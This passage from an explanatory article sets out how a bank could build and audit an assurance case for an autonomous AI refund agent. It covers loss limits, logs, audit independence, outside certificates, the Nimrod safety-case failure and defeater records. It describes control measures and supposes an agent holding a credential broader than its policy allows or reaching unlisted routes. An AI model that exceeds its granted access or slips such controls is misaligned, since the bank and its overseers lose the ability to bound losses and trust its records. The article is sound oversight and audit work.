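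Three of these rows support the argument about losses. If the nightly limit applied throughout, the program counted correctly and the agent had no other way to move money, the bank cannot have paid out more than $150,000. The bank should also state its assumptions, for example that the supplier did not change the model without changing its version name and that no administrator helped a fraudster.

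The weakest part of the case is probably the list of what the agent could reach. A route missing from the list would undermine the claims about both authority and losses. OpenAI and Anthropic were each wrong for months about what their agents could reach.

The bank should decide in advance what would count against it. Zhao proposes that a firm settle the policy, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the decision rule before anyone reaches a verdict. A single genuine refund of $210 would contradict the claim about authority, even if other records were missing. To support the claim, the bank would have to show that its records captured every action and every action complied. If it had lost the customer database's access log for 02:00 to 03:00, the verdict would be "undecidable", and the auditor would name the missing log.

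That rule works better for the claim about authority than for the claim about losses, because there may have been no fault that night. The night's records can show that the controls were on, but the bank needs tests and drills to show that the controls would have stopped a fault.

Hsu and colleagues propose a similar claim for agents in finance. The claim covers how autonomous the agent is, where it works, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls contain it. The dispute agent would fall in T4, the highest of their five tiers of autonomy, because no one approves its actions as it takes them. At that tier, the bank needs evidence that the system can reach a safe state by itself.

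They would also have the bank label every entry in the file as measured, checked against the running system, taken from a document or vouched for by someone. Suppose the bank's policy allows the agent only to read customer files, but the agent's credential also lets it change them. The file should record that conflict, and a test should establish what the agent can really do.

Neither proposal has been used much in practice. Zhao's worked example uses invented records, and Hsu and colleagues say the next step is to compile profiles of real agents.

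### Evidence the bank can't create later

Before release, the bank produces approvals, test results, drill reports and the reasons for its limits. During the run, its systems record the settings in force, what the agent read and did, and whether the monitor was working. Afterwards, staff compare the records, review a sample of decisions and investigate anything odd.

Staff can repeat most of the later work if the records survive. They can compare the log with the payment system again next year, and rerun the tests if the supplier still offers the old model. But if the payment program kept no history of its settings, nobody can establish in January that the $200 limit was on at 03:12 on a December night. Zhao makes the related point that evidence from before a run shows what an agent could do but not what it did.

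The executive also has to give her approval before launch. If she signs in January, her signature shows only what she thought then. The bank likewise has to choose the pass mark before it sees the test results. It can prove the order of events by lodging a hash of the approval and the test plan with a third party before launch, as it does with its logs.

The bank should draft the case before the agent's first night, because it can't go back for records it didn't keep. If the draft includes a claim that no planned record could support, engineers still have time to add a record or narrow the claim.

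### Who checks the case?

The risk function should read the argument before release, repeat some of the tests and look for missing claims. Internal audit works later and more independently. Its auditors might choose five nights from the past quarter and try to rebuild the case for each from records in the original systems. They should choose the nights themselves, since the card department would be tempted to offer its best ones.

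Examiners can't repeat all of this, so they test how far they can rely on the bank's auditors. An earlier edition of the OCC's *Internal and External Audits* handbook tells examiners to review a sample of internal audit work, preferably from high-risk areas, technology audits and new activities. An audit of the dispute agent fits all three descriptions. The OCC's new framework for AI also lists internal audit and independent challenge under its assurance pillar.

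*Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*, an article in Risk.net, reports warnings that US agencies with fewer staff may rely too heavily on banks' auditors, which could put those auditors under more pressure from the business. Examiners still ask their own questions about AI, which by June came up in every routine examination by the OCC and the Federal Reserve, according to Tolomia (2026).

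#### What outside certificates cover

A bank can add reports from outside assessors to its pack, but each covers something different.

| Document | What it covers | What it leaves open about 2 December |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report, type 1 | The design of a supplier's controls on one date | Whether those controls worked |
| SOC 2 report, type 2 | The design and operation of a supplier's controls over a period | Whether the bank's own limits worked, and whether the supplier's controls still worked if the period had ended |
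| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An organisation's system for managing AI | What any particular agent did |
| AIUC-1 certificate | An AI product, in the example below | How the bank set up the product and what it did that night |

SOC 2 is the American accountants' standard report on a service company. It can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, as EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its trust services criteria* explains, but a supplier need not include all five. The bank should check that the report includes processing integrity (whether a system processes data completely and accurately), which is probably the most relevant to refunds. KPMG expects forthcoming changes to the criteria to cover AI.

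Some SOC reports deserve more trust than others. The Journal of Accountancy's *Performing an attest engagement* reports that accountants have warned that a push for high volumes of "fast and easy" reports may reduce quality and objectivity. The bank should read the opinion at the front and also check which tests the auditor performed and which failed.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for the policies, roles and procedures with which an organisation manages AI. A companion standard published in July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2025). *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), from India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces many of those rules. A certifier may not advise its clients on managing AI or carry out their internal audits. It must have insurance or similar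 cover for damage arising from its certification work, but under the rules this "is not product liability".

Certifying a firm's management system does not show that a particular process worked on a particular night. Suppose a certifier visits the invented bank in June and confirms that its procedures require two people to approve any change to a refund limit. On 2 December an engineer bypasses the procedure and switches off the check that limits each refund to $200. The agent runs overnight without that limit, but the certificate remains valid. Hsu and colleagues call ISO/IEC 42001 the closest existing scheme to certification, but note that it provides no evidence about how any particular agent behaves.

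Newer certificates cover the agent more directly. In May, Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software for auditors, announced that its platform had gained AIUC-1 certification. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company developed AIUC-1 and offers certification, auditing and insurance for AI agents. An insurer has a reason to make its certificates accurate, because it may have to pay when an agent fails, but it also earns money by selling cover. A bank that bought a certified agent would still need evidence of the instructions, permissions and limits it gave the agent.

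The bank could hire an accountant to give an outside opinion on the dispute process by examining specific claims over, say, three months. Zhao notes that under the international standard for such work, the accountant must first ask whether the criteria are suitable and the necessary evidence can be obtained. Even then, the accountant would normally test a sample, which might not include 2 December.

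### The Nimrod objection

The main criticism of assurance cases is that organisations write them to confirm what they already believe. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, when leaking fuel met a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod's safety case, completed the year before, had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

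Charles Haddon-Cave led that inquiry and wrote *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he recalled that the manufacturers had written the safety case and that nobody at the Nimrod's home base had taken part. Few people there knew it existed. About 40% of the risks in it were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

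Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years (review summary, extracted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). A bank could make the same assumption about an agent that has run for 200 nights without incident. Its staff would look for evidence that the limits hold, find plenty, and never ask what happens when payment confirmations arrive late.

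Auditors may miss the problem too. Haddon-Cave found that audits of safety cases tended to examine the process rather than the substance. A former railway inspector had told the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. According to an opinion article in American Banker, neither Enron's risk committee nor WorldCom's internal audit provided a real challenge.

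Haddon-Cave still thought safety cases invaluable. He recommended calling them "Risk Cases", keeping them short and having front-line staff help write them. The invented bank could ask clerks who used to settle disputes by hand to help, since they know how customers and merchants behave. It should also claim that particular risks are under control, as in the top claim above, and not that the agent is safe in general.

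### Building doubt into the case

Independent reviewers can help, but *Assurance 2.0* (2020) points out that they often arrive when the case is nearly finished. It recommends searching systematically for "defeaters" (doubts or objections that could undermine the argument) and recording each one and its answer in writing. A bank can go further and have a second team write a countercase arguing that the top claim is false. For the dispute agent, that team would try to show how the bank could lose more than $150,000 in a night without anyone stopping it.

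*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes four kinds of doubt, each of which could apply to the invented bank:

- The reasoning may have a gap, as when a limit on card refunds supposedly caps all losses.
- The evidence may be poor, as when 3,000 test cases are rewordings of 100 complaints.
- The reasoning may be valid but unsound in practice, as when it assumes that every amount in the payment program is positive.
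- Outside conditions may change, as when fraudsters invent a new story in December.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a form for recording such doubts, where each one came from, and which parts of the case it affects. A card about late payment confirmations might name the tester who raised the problem in March and list the claims it affects, such as those about limits and monitoring. The bank would then add the date a test showed that the duplicate check worked. If the doubt is still open at launch, the executive should see the card before she signs. These cards can become mere paperwork too, so internal audit should check whether any card has led the bank to change the process or delay a release.

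Reviewers also need to be independent in practice. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade audits of AI agents on who controls the auditor, whether the auditor relies on the same kind of model or tools as the agent, and whether the evidence is more than the audited party's own account. The lowest of the three grades determines the result. Suppose internal audit reviews the dispute agent with an AI tool built on the same model, using logs exported by the card department. The auditors report to the board, but the tool may miss the same errors as the agent and the evidence comes from the people under review, so the audit would score poorly. Taking the payment records directly from the payment system would remove the second weakness.

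Hsu and colleagues apply a similar rule to the evidence. If outsiders have tested three parts of a claim and the bank has only asserted the fourth, the whole claim gets the lowest level. They also suggest judging a trial of their tests partly by whether the findings surprise the firm, for example a control that exists on paper but that nobody had configured. A bank whose tests never surprise it may have the same problem as the Nimrod safety case.

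Finally, the bank should write down what would make it withdraw the claim. In both of Hsu and colleagues' examples, the claim expires after a month even if nothing has changed that would require new tests. The invented bank might also withdraw its claim after a failed drill, or if it can't match a refund in the payment system to the log within a day. Somebody under pressure to keep the agent running could ignore a condition that exists only in a document. So the payment program should check at 22:00 that the case hasn't expired and that no withdrawal condition has been met. If either check fails, the program should reject all the agent's proposals until the risk function has reviewed the case.
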